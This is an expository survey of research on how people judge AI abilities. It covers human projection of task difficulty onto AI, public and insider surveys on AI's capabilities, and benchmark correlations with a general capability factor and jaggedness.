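There is much less evidence that seeing one AI system succeed makes people more confident in another. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* interviewed 20 students who were trying Microsoft's Copilot for the first time, most of whom had used ChatGPT or another chatbot before. The students brought their existing habits, including conflicting theories about how to word a request. One had learned from social media to tell ChatGPT to assume it was an expert before asking it to read a paper. So people apply what they have learned about one chatbot to another, but the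 interviews did not measure whether one chatbot's success raised anyone's confidence in the next.

None of these experiments measured whether one AI system's success raises people's expectations of others, as it does when people hear about AlphaGo or the bar exam and conclude that AI in general has become more capable. The findings on failure suggest conflicting predictions. If people think that algorithms are all alike, a success by one should change their expectations of the rest as readily as a failure does. But people may also see a success as the work of one exceptional system, and a mistake as typical of them all. Longoni and colleagues' method could test this with very little change. Participants could read a story in which Arkansas's algorithm finds errors that officials had missed for years, then say what they expect of Kentucky's.

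## Experiments on judging AI by what people find hard

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible" to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*, which people usually simplify to "what is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa". Chess is a common example, because it was harder to build a robot that could move the pieces than a program that could choose the moves.

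Moravec's explanation was that animals have had about a billion years to evolve perception and movement, so people do both very well without noticing how difficult they are. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seemed hard only because people had not yet mastered it.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the critics of GPT-4's exam results, argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would need a broad sample of tasks, including many that AI researchers find uninteresting. Some of these are easy for both people and machines, like tic-tac-toe, and others are hard for both, like predicting stock prices. Without them, the remaining tasks fit the paradox. The paradox has also been a poor guide to future progress in AI. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill that machines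 lacked until deep learning greatly improved it around 2012, using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book.

Human projection is the opposite assumption, that an AI finds the same things hard as people do. Both assumptions treat human difficulty as a guide to what AI can do, so both are misleading if human difficulty is unrelated to AI ability.

### What a success or failure seems to prove

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, modeled human projection mathematically and tested the model in three experiments. In the model, a person assumes that whoever does a set of tasks has a single level of ability, θ, and that each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A success is stronger evidence of high ability if the task was hard, and a failure is stronger evidence of low ability if the task was easy.

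For example, suppose an examiner knows that a candidate is either strong or weak, with equal probability, and that they answer questions correctly at these rates:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candidate | 96% | 60% |
| Weak candidate | 80% | 20% |

Strong candidates get an easy question wrong 4% of the time and weak ones 20%, so a wrong answer lowers the chance that the candidate is strong to 4/(4 + 20), or 17%. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

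| What the examiner has seen | Chance that the candidate is strong | Chance of getting another hard question right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Easy question right | 55% | 42% |
| Hard question right | 75% | 50% |
| Hard question wrong | 33% | 33% |
| Easy question wrong | 17% | 27% |

(Dreyfuss and Raux print their formal condition for failures the wrong way round, which would make failing a hard task more damaging. Their predictions and experiments use the version given here.)

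In this example, the strong candidate's odds of success are six times the weak candidate's on both kinds of question. Constant ratios like this define the Rasch model, one of the simplest formulas for scoring exams.

Suppose instead that the candidate is an AI, and that questions people find hard are no harder for it than questions they find easy. A strong AI gets 90% of all questions right and a weak one gets 70%. After one wrong answer, the chance that the AI is strong is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, whether the question was easy or hard for people. Its chance of getting the next question right is then 75%. After seeing it fail an easy question, an examiner using the table for human candidates would put its chance of getting a hard one right at only 27%.

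People may project only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person thinks a task has for an AI as

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. They derive this by assuming that a person starts from human difficulty and then adjusts for a rough impression of what the AI finds hard. The less reliable that impression is, the larger λ should be. If its typical error is twice that of the starting guess, λ is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. So someone who knows little about AI may be right to project, and Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias.

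### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

For the first experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school maths test. They measured each question's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, got 82% of the questions right, compared with 67% for people. But it got about a fifth wrong at every level of difficulty, so its performance didn't correlate with how hard people found the questions.

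Next, 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person had done on ten of the questions, and 911 others predicted how ChatGPT had done. For every 10 points of extra difficulty, estimates fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and 65% for the hardest, although its true success rate was about 82% on both.

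Their average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, which was almost exactly right, but they expected too much of it on easy questions and too little on hard ones.

Estimates fell less steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT than for people, but participants may still have fully projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, treating it like a person who is very good at maths. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people's scores lowered their estimates for people by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

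Next, participants estimated the chance of a right answer to another hard question, saw one result on a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers reported that seeing a right answer to a hard question raised estimates for ChatGPT by about 13 points more than seeing a right answer to an easy one. Seeing a wrong answer to an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than seeing a wrong answer to a hard one.

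Similarity could also explain the 13-point difference. Participants were always predicting the result on a hard question, so a success on another hard question was more similar to what they were predicting. The 5-point difference is better evidence for projection, because similarity cannot explain it and would instead have given failures on hard questions more weight.

### All or nothing

Suppose a firm has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Its staff succeed at 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, while an AI succeeds at 66% of each. The firm should leave the easy tasks to its staff and give the hard ones to the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a manager who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI can never settle on this arrangement.

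If the manager tries the AI only on hard tasks, it easily beats the staff, so the manager concludes that it has more ability and should also be better at easy tasks. Under the Rasch model, the manager would expect the AI to succeed at about 96% of the easy tasks, and would hand those over too. If the manager tries the AI only on easy tasks, it does worse than the staff, so the manager stops using it altogether.

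Dreyfuss and Raux look for a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, the manager's choice is the best one given their belief, and no other belief they would consider fits the results of that choice better. Never using the AI is always an equilibrium, because a manager who never tries it sees nothing to contradict a low opinion of it. Using it for everything is an equilibrium if the single level of ability that best fits all its results is higher than the staff's. Under the Rasch model, this means the AI must have a higher average success rate across the two kinds of task. Here the AI averages 66% and the staff 50.5%.

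The same reasoning explains why projection first delays adoption and then makes it excessive. Suppose the AI improves over the years, and at any given time is equally good at easy and hard tasks:

| AI's success rate on all tasks | Best use | What a manager who projects fully can settle on |
|---|---|---|
| Below 23% | None | None |
| 23% to 50.5% | Hard tasks only | None |
| 50.5% to 78% | Hard tasks only | All tasks, or none |
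| Above 78% | All tasks | All tasks, or none |

A real manager could avoid the problem by keeping separate records for easy and hard tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people do this. Participants chose whether a person or an AI would answer each of 30 easy and 30 hard maths questions, with the same success rates as in the example. They saw whether each choice succeeded, and at the end they decided who would answer ten more questions of each kind.

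The researchers told one group that the AI was called Morgan. It had a human-like logo, and its sample answers appeared gradually, as if someone were typing. The other group saw a nameless "black box" with no references to anything human. In the final decision, 34% of the 59 people in the Morgan group gave the AI all the questions, compared with 15% of the 58 in the black-box group. The Morgan group was also less likely to make the best choice, which was to use the AI only for hard questions (55% compared with 73%).

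Using the AI for everything was a fairly small mistake, since it would get an average of 13.2 questions right out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best arrangement. Most people in both groups chose the best arrangement. That would be impossible under full projection, so the theorem describes an extreme case. Still, a third of the Morgan group used the AI for everything after seeing 60 results.

These groups were small and came from the second sample. In the first sample of 309 people, the black box also made people less likely to give the AI everything, but no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many participants had misjudged which questions people found harder, so they told the second sample which questions were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level. Their explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the first results.

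The experiment suggests that presenting an AI as human-like can make people misjudge it. In the Morgan group, people who thought the AI was good at one kind of question also tended to think it was good at the other, while the black-box group's estimates for the two kinds were uncorrelated by the end. Kelly and colleagues found that people also mistakenly linked an AI's abilities in different trivia topics, and human-like presentation may be one cause. Companies give chatbots names and conversational manners partly to make people comfortable, and earlier research found that human-like features increase trust.

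People also expect AI to choose as humans would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked participants to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

Dreyfuss and Raux's third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey searches a collection of answers that people have checked for the closest match to a user's question, so its mistakes are usually good answers to a different question. When a parent asks which brand of car seat is best, for instance, one wrong answer explains where in the car to install the seat, and another discusses brands of baby food. Neither answer helps the parent, but a person might make the first mistake.

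The researchers found five pairs of real mistakes that parents rated as equally useless, but not equally likely to come from a reasonable person. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Of the parents who saw the more human mistakes, 49% chose a link to Dewey over a link to a list of parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes. The second group's estimates of Dewey's accuracy also fell 80% further. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey.

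The strange mistakes misled parents about Dewey, which was the same chatbot in both groups and gave useful answers most of the time. But the parents' reaction may still have been sensible, because chatbots that confuse car seats with baby food may usually be worse than chatbots that don't. The experiment used only one chatbot, so it cannot show whether they are.

### A null result

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested a prediction, preregistered before data collection, that people would use an AI less after seeing it fail at easy tasks than after seeing it fail at hard ones. The results did not support this prediction.

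The 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then wrote instructions for eight new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each. The computer set a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. It was therefore in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth. Someone who expected the tool to succeed half the time should have bid about 25 cents.

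Participants bid an average of 27 cents after the tool made one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Its success rates were 90%, 70% and 50%, so the expected winnings were 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants therefore bid less than the expected winnings, and their bids fell only slightly as the number of errors rose. They may have doubted their own instructions or disliked risk, but the pattern also fits undergeneralization.

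Participants bid an average of 23 cents after seeing errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after seeing errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so the result does not rule out a real difference of 2 or 3 cents.

This result does not clearly contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, because their model does not clearly predict a difference here. All the participants saw the same ten diagrams, so those who saw the tool fail at easy ones also saw it succeed at hard ones. In the exam example, suppose a candidate gets an easy question wrong and a hard one right. A strong candidate does this 2.4% of the time (0.04 × 0.60) and a weak one 4% (0.20 × 0.20), so the chance that the candidate is strong is 37.5%. For a candidate who gets the easy question right and the hard one wrong, the probabilities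 are 38.4% and 64%, and the chance that the candidate is strong is again 37.5%.

Under the Rasch model, when everyone attempts the same questions, the estimate of ability depends only on the number of right answers, so missing an easier question is always balanced by getting a harder one right. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants either saw a single result or saw different mistakes alongside the same successes, so nothing offset a failure on an easy question or a strange mistake. Other formulas could predict some difference in the diagram experiment, but its null result is weak evidence against projection.

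Anthis and colleagues expected a difference for another reason. They thought that failures on easy tasks would make the tool seem unpredictable, and that people would bid less because they dislike risk. To explain why this did not happen, they distinguish between whether an AI's abilities match what people expect and how clearly people can see what those abilities are. A calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's, since it is excellent at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but people rely on it because they know exactly what it can do. The diagram tool's failures also followed a simple pattern. Someone who noticed that it failed only at simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, and their average bid might not change.

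The tool's presentation may also have mattered, since a diagram generator seems less like a person than Morgan does. Anthis and colleagues propose a further experiment in which the pattern of errors is harder to spot. Showing some participants only the failures would also help, because successes would no longer offset them.

Two other findings suggest that errors on easy diagrams still do some harm. Before and after the experiment, participants answered questions about AI in general, such as whether it made them more productive. Errors on easy diagrams hurt these opinions more than errors on hard ones (p = 0.036), so people may have kept using the tool while thinking less of AI as a whole. Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. The researchers found this while exploring the data, so it needs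 a separate test.

### Does human difficulty predict AI mistakes?

How much people are misled by projecting human difficulty onto an AI depends on how well that difficulty predicts the AI's mistakes. It did not predict ChatGPT's mistakes in maths, but a larger study found a strong relationship. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing information such as schedules. Almost without exception, the models got fewer questions right as the questions became harder for people.

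The two studies' results may differ because Zhou and colleagues used a wider range of questions, up to sums with 100-digit numbers and graduate-level chemistry. Neither study found that AI did better on the questions people found harder, which is what the popular version of Moravec's paradox would predict. But both used written questions, whereas Moravec was mainly contrasting reasoning with seeing and moving. So for many written tasks, it is reasonable to start by assuming that AI will do worse on what people find harder.

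Those models still made mistakes on very easy questions, so it was not safe to assume they would get a question right because people found it easy. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. None of Meta's LLaMA models got even 60% of the easiest questions right in any of the five areas. Early models often failed to answer, while later ones tended to give plausible wrong answers, which users were less likely to notice.

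In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because these examples were selected, they show that such failures happened but not how often. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, and the best now get most, but not all, easy questions right.

An improvement can lead people to ask a model questions that it gets wrong, as with the imaginary calculus models. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody used the earliest language models for addition, because they obviously could not add. Later models could add numbers with 50 digits or more, which gave people a reason to trust them with sums. But those models might still get 3,913 plus 92 wrong.

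## Surveys of what people think AI can do

Participants in experiments judge AI by the few answers researchers show them. Surveys cover a much wider range of tasks, and the people who respond base their opinions on the news, friends and their own use of AI.

One of the largest is the Anthropic Public Record. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over on behalf of Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models. For each of 14 workplace tasks, people rated on a five-point scale how well "an AI tool or application could perform this task today". AI did best on research, where 75% rated it as good as humans or better. It did worst on service and support, at 44%. (The other 56% includes people who skipped the question or did not know, so not all of them thought AI was worse.)

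The gap between those figures means that at least 31% of respondents rated AI as good as humans at research but not at support. Full human projection does not easily explain this, because it would lead people to expect an AI that can match a researcher to easily match a support agent. Many of these respondents have probably had frustrating exchanges with a company's chatbot, which may have influenced their ratings more than headlines did, but the survey did not include a question about their reasons.

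It is hard to tell whether the 75% were right, because "research" can mean finding and summarising information or designing an experiment that nobody has tried. A model might be better than most people at the first and much worse than a scientist at the second, so two people with the same opinion of AI could give different ratings.

### The public and AI insiders

In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults, recruited online by the polling company Morning Consult, and 1,334 of its own staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report the results. Both groups estimated when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not any company used it. According to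 a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the public and the staff had similar views of what AI could already do. They differed greatly about the future, and also about how much time AI was saving them:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
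| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |

The agreement between the public and Anthropic's staff about AI's present abilities is evidence against the idea that headline results have led the public to overestimate AI. If they had, the public should have rated AI higher than the staff did, since the staff build and use some of the strongest models every day. This evidence is not conclusive, because the staff may overrate their own product, and two groups can agree on average while many individuals in both are wrong. The comparison also makes the public look slightly better informed than it is, because the results for each question exclude people who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of the public depending on the question.

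Among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups have had different experiences of what AI can do, and doubt that they have different theories of the labour market. Neither group seems to generalize more boldly than the other from their own jobs to the economy, but the staff start from a much higher estimate of how much of their own work AI will do.

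Headlines can exaggerate survey results. In June 2026, Anthropic published a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, in which 33% said AI could do 30% to 60% of their work tasks, 14% said 60% to 90%, and about 4% said all of them. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic调研：约半数Claude用户称AI已可承担一半以上的工作* (2026), said in its headline that about half of users thought AI could do at least half their work. But 51% is the share who said 30% or more. Only 18% said 60% or more, and an unknown part of the 33% had half or more in mind. The survey also covered only people who had chosen to use Claude.

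### Believing AI able and wanting it used

The Anthropic Public Record also asked people how much AI involvement they would prefer in their own jobs for each of the 14 tasks. For most tasks, a majority wanted none. Nearly half wanted none even for research and data analysis, where respondents thought AI was most capable. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents must have thought AI was as good as humans at research and still wanted no AI involvement in it in their own jobs.

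People were more willing to accept AI for tasks they thought it did well, so belief in AI's ability does seem to matter. However, this pattern compares tasks, and does not show that someone who came to think more highly of AI would want more of it. They might want less, because a more capable AI would seem a greater threat to their job, and AI taking jobs was the most common fear in the survey, at 64%. People who used AI at work every day were less worried about job loss than people who never did (54% compared with 70%). Daily users may have seen AI's limits, or they may have been more optimistic to begin with.

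How willing people are to accept AI in medicine depends heavily on the task. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, carried out in late June 2026, that covered eight healthcare tasks. People were most open to AI translating for patients. 26% would let it work alone, another 52% would accept it with a final human review, and 12% wanted no AI. They were least open to AI deciding insurance claims, where 5% would let it work alone and 46% wanted no AI. About half or more would let AI help analyse or explain scans and lab results with human review. Yet 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care for things like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable.

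These answers can reflect what people want AI to do as well as what they think it can do, so they don't reliably rank its perceived abilities. Someone may believe a program could apply an insurance policy's rules well but object to an insurer using it to turn down patients. Others may want a doctor they can question. About half of respondents thought AI would make the relationship between patients and doctors worse, which is a reason to resist even a program that never makes a mistake.

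Answers about risk are just as hard to interpret, because one person may be alarmed that AI seems able to do almost anything, and another that it seems to get everything wrong. In a September 2026 poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. The Democrats could have had a higher or lower opinion of AI's abilities than the Republicans.

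This also explains how insiders and the public can look far apart in one survey and close together in another. Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin in an interview that earlier Pew surveys had found a wary public and very optimistic AI experts, a gap described as "night and day" in the interview's summary. The two groups can feel this differently about AI and still broadly agree on what it can do now.

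People's use of AI doesn't show what they think of it either. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative survey to measure how American workers use AI in different occupations and tasks. "Exposure scores", which estimate how suitable a task is for AI, explained only some of the differences in use. In most of the occupations and tasks where people used AI, fewer than half of workers did so, so people doing nearly the same work often made different choices. A worker who avoids AI may think it is useless, or may have an employer who forbids it or a routine that already works.

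### Polls before and after famous results

The mathematics results of 2026 offered a chance to test whether headlines change beliefs, by running the same poll just before and just after a famous result. Morning Consult repeated Anthropic's questions with 7,613 American adults from 17 to 24 September, about a month after the first poll. The share who expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, more than any other answer. Even if only half of each sample answered about 2030, and a fifth of those said they did not know, chance alone would usually move the figure by only one or two points. The rise is therefore probably real, although choosing the largest of many changes exaggerates it a little.

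AI had already achieved major results in mathematics before the August poll. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates AI's ability to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics to about the middle of May. In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. Morning Consult began its first poll a few days after the announcement. If that news raised people's expectations, the August figure already included some of the effect, and the comparison with September would miss that part.

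There is little sign that the rise spread to people's expectations about the economy. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model to calculate the growth they implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% in August and 5.6% in September. If people had concluded from the mathematics that AI would soon transform every kind of work, the median should have risen more. But the model depends mostly on other answers, such as how much time AI saves, and a month is a short time for people to rethink their jobs.

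YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans on 21 November whether they thought AI would be able to solve "math problems that the best human mathematicians can't." AI had been doing this for months. In October alone, OpenAI had released hundreds of new results, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The correct answer was yes, so at first sight the question tests whether the public had heard the news.

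The question's wording makes it a weak test of whether people know about these results. Someone who had never heard of them could say yes because they expect computers to be good at maths. Someone who had followed them closely could say no because they think mathematicians would have solved the same problems eventually, so "can't" is wrong. Asking about the future also suggests that AI has not done this yet. It would be better to ask whether AI *has* solved a famous problem that had defeated mathematicians, and then ask the same people what else they think it can do.

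People who did see the news got different messages from it. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model had correctly answered six or seven of ten research-level questions. Many readers would take a C– to mean AI was mediocre at maths, although very few people could have answered even one of those questions. A headline about an impressive result can therefore lead people to undergeneralize.

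In 2022 and again in June 2026, Pew asked Americans whether using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment would lead to better or worse health for patients. In 2026, 37% expected better health, 36% expected worse, and 26% expected little difference. These figures had hardly changed since 2022, although language models had since gotten nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. If many people had inferred from those scores that AI would make patients healthier, the share expecting better health should have gone up.

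Although the total stayed steady, younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share expecting worse health rose from 29% to 45%, while among those aged 65 and over, the share expecting better health rose by 8 points to 42%. Young adults may have come to think less of AI's medical ability, or they may think it is very able but dislike what hospitals will do with it. Pew did not ask the same people both times whether they had heard about any exam, so the figures do not separate the effect of headlines from other influences on opinion over those four years.

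The same problem affects any single poll. One respondent may rate AI highly at data analysis because of its score on an exam, and another because they watched it analyse a spreadsheet the day before. Only the first could be overgeneralizing, but both give the same answer.

### Too high, too low or uneven?

There is no test score to compare with people's survey answers about broad categories like "research". The best comparisons of belief with performance come from experiments such as Dreyfuss and Raux's, in which participants judged ChatGPT's average maths score well but misjudged how it would do on easy and hard questions. The agreement between the public and Anthropic's staff also suggests that people's average view of AI is reasonable.

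People therefore probably overestimate AI at some tasks and underestimate it at others, and the surveys give little support to the idea that they mainly overestimate it. For the hardest intellectual work, they may well mostly underestimate it. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI had solved problems that had defeated the best mathematicians, 56% of those who gave an answer did not expect it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This does not prove they were wrong, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and someone could know about every one of those results and still doubt that AI will discover a new drug or particle by then.

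Overestimates are more likely to go unnoticed when a survey treats many different tasks as one. Pew, for example, didn't specify a language when it asked about translating for patients, although AI handles some languages much worse than others.

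## How far one benchmark score predicts another

Language models can attempt almost any written test, and researchers have now run hundreds of these models on the same benchmarks. This lets them measure correlations between AI abilities, which was impossible when each program did only one thing, as Deep Blue did with chess.

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, which is the best argument for generalizing from a single score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks and measured how well the rankings matched. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a maths test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another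 coding test.

If we treat 0.73 as an ordinary correlation, a model that scores two standard deviations above average on one benchmark should score about 1.5 standard deviations above average on another. If scores follow a bell curve, the model has a 98% chance of beating the average on the second benchmark.

### A general factor in AI

Researchers use *factor analysis* to find out whether a few hidden quantities could explain many correlations. In the simplest case there is only one hidden quantity, g, and a model's score on a benchmark is

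score = λg + u

Here λ, the *loading*, measures how strongly the benchmark depends on g, and u is the part of the score unrelated to other benchmarks. If all the quantities are standardized, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations, and add a second factor if one does not fit well enough.

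*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations (each is one model at one effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. In Zhu's data, this first component captured 79.4%. A simple formula shows where such a high figure comes from. If there are n benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

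(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With twelve benchmarks, the share is 8% if r is 0, 54% if r is 0.5, and 79.4% if r is about 0.775, which is close to the average r that Zhu found.

A second component would suggest another broad ability, but random data also produce components. Zhu therefore compared each component with the corresponding one from a same-sized table of random numbers. The first was much larger than its random counterpart (9.53 compared with 1.79), but the second was smaller (0.91 compared with 1.57), so one component is enough by this test.

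Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component usually accounts for only 40% to 60% of the variation in people's mental test scores. Scores on different tests are therefore more closely correlated in language models than in people, so it is safer to assume that the best model at one task is probably among the best at others than to assume the same about a job applicant.

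Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work, including GDPval, which consists of professional tasks. They might have formed a factor of their own, separate from academic tests, but they did not. Zhu then tried to predict each of the four from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the scores, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. So the average misses a little, but not much. (All of these are still tests, and Zhu leaves open whether the scores predict performance in real professional work.)

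### Better than other models or better than people

None of these correlations compares AI with people. Suppose two models and two groups of people took the same tests, with these invented results:

| | Competition maths | Counting objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 90% | 70% |
| Expert mathematicians | 75% | 98% |
| People in general | 5% | 98% |

Model B scores higher than model A at both maths and counting, so the two sets of scores have a correlation of 1 across the models. But model B beats the experts by 15 points at maths and does 28 points worse than people at counting, so someone who sees its maths result may wrongly expect it to beat people at counting too.

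The correlation does not measure how high the scores were, because its formula subtracts the models' average from each score. If both models' counting scores rose by 30 points, model B would count better than people, but the correlation would still be 1. A real study with hundreds of models has the same limitation.

A headline such as "best score yet" compares a model with other models, while "beats 90% of lawyers" compares it with people. The correlations between benchmark scores don't support assuming that the model will compare as well with people on another task.

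### The effect of release date

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models researchers include. If every pupil in a primary school took a reading test and ran a race, the scores would be correlated, because ten-year-olds are better at both than five-year-olds. Within a single class, the correlation might almost disappear.

Epoch AI warns that the range of models tested affects its figures for how well one benchmark score predicts another. Its results for one benchmark range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart would come out in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability for two tests to rank them differently.

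In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor (R² = 0.505). To remove its effect, Zhu predicted each score from the model's release date, subtracted the prediction from the real score, and repeated the factor analysis on the differences. The first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. These figures come from an analysis with three factors, because with only one its share would always be 100%. The sample is too small to estimate the drop precisely, and the 95% interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of 33.

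Zhu adapted a method from Kearns, who had earlier removed the effect of model size from an older leaderboard. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. At 0.48, a model that scores two standard deviations above the average for its size on one benchmark should score about one standard deviation above it on another, and it has an 86% chance of scoring above average on that second benchmark.

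Newer models are better, so the raw correlations are real. But a reader who knows that a model is new and comes from a leading company can already expect it to be good at most things, so a record on one benchmark should change that expectation by less than the raw correlation suggests. The raw correlation also overstates how well one score predicts another for a buyer choosing between models released in the same month, because release date cannot explain any difference between them.

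### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores correlate. Which one is correct affects how far people can generalize from those scores to untested tasks.

The "deep" explanation for why benchmark scores rise together is that a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve only that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. On this view, scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all the improvements at once.

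AlphaGo fits the contingent explanation because its skill at Go gave it no other skills. Early large language models fit the deep explanation, because training them to predict the next word in ordinary web text made them better at many language tasks than programs engineers had built for those tasks.

Epoch AI examined the variation in benchmark scores that remained after removing the general factor. That factor, the first component, captured only about half the variation, perhaps because the analysis used a different set of benchmarks and estimated many missing scores. A second component, only just larger than chance would produce, gave positive weights to tests of operating software over many steps and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the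 five lowest were all from OpenAI.

This is some evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and similar work, and its models did well there without becoming exceptional at advanced maths. The evidence is weak, as the analysis notes, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports the contingent explanation, since they would have less reason to buy data for each industry if improving one ability improved them all. But this evidence is also inconclusive, because training on specialised data might help with other tasks too.

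A better test would be to give models an unusual task that no developer had worked on and see whether the scores still followed the general factor. But outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual.

A record score in maths is good evidence about tasks that nobody has measured if the deep explanation is right, but only about tasks that developers were also working on if the contingent one is right. Those tasks probably have well-known benchmarks, and researchers use the same benchmarks to calculate the correlations. In that case, scores could correlate strongly across benchmarks but much less with performance on other tasks.

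### A jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index of how uneven a model is compared with people. For each task they calculate

z = (model's score − people's average) / people's standard deviation

A z of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the human average. Any z above 3 counts as 3, and any below −3 counts as −3, so that one extreme result cannot dominate. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's z values across tasks:

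J = √( average of (z − z̄)² )

where z̄ is the average of the z values. A model that is equally far above people at everything has a J of 0, and so does a model that is equally far below them.

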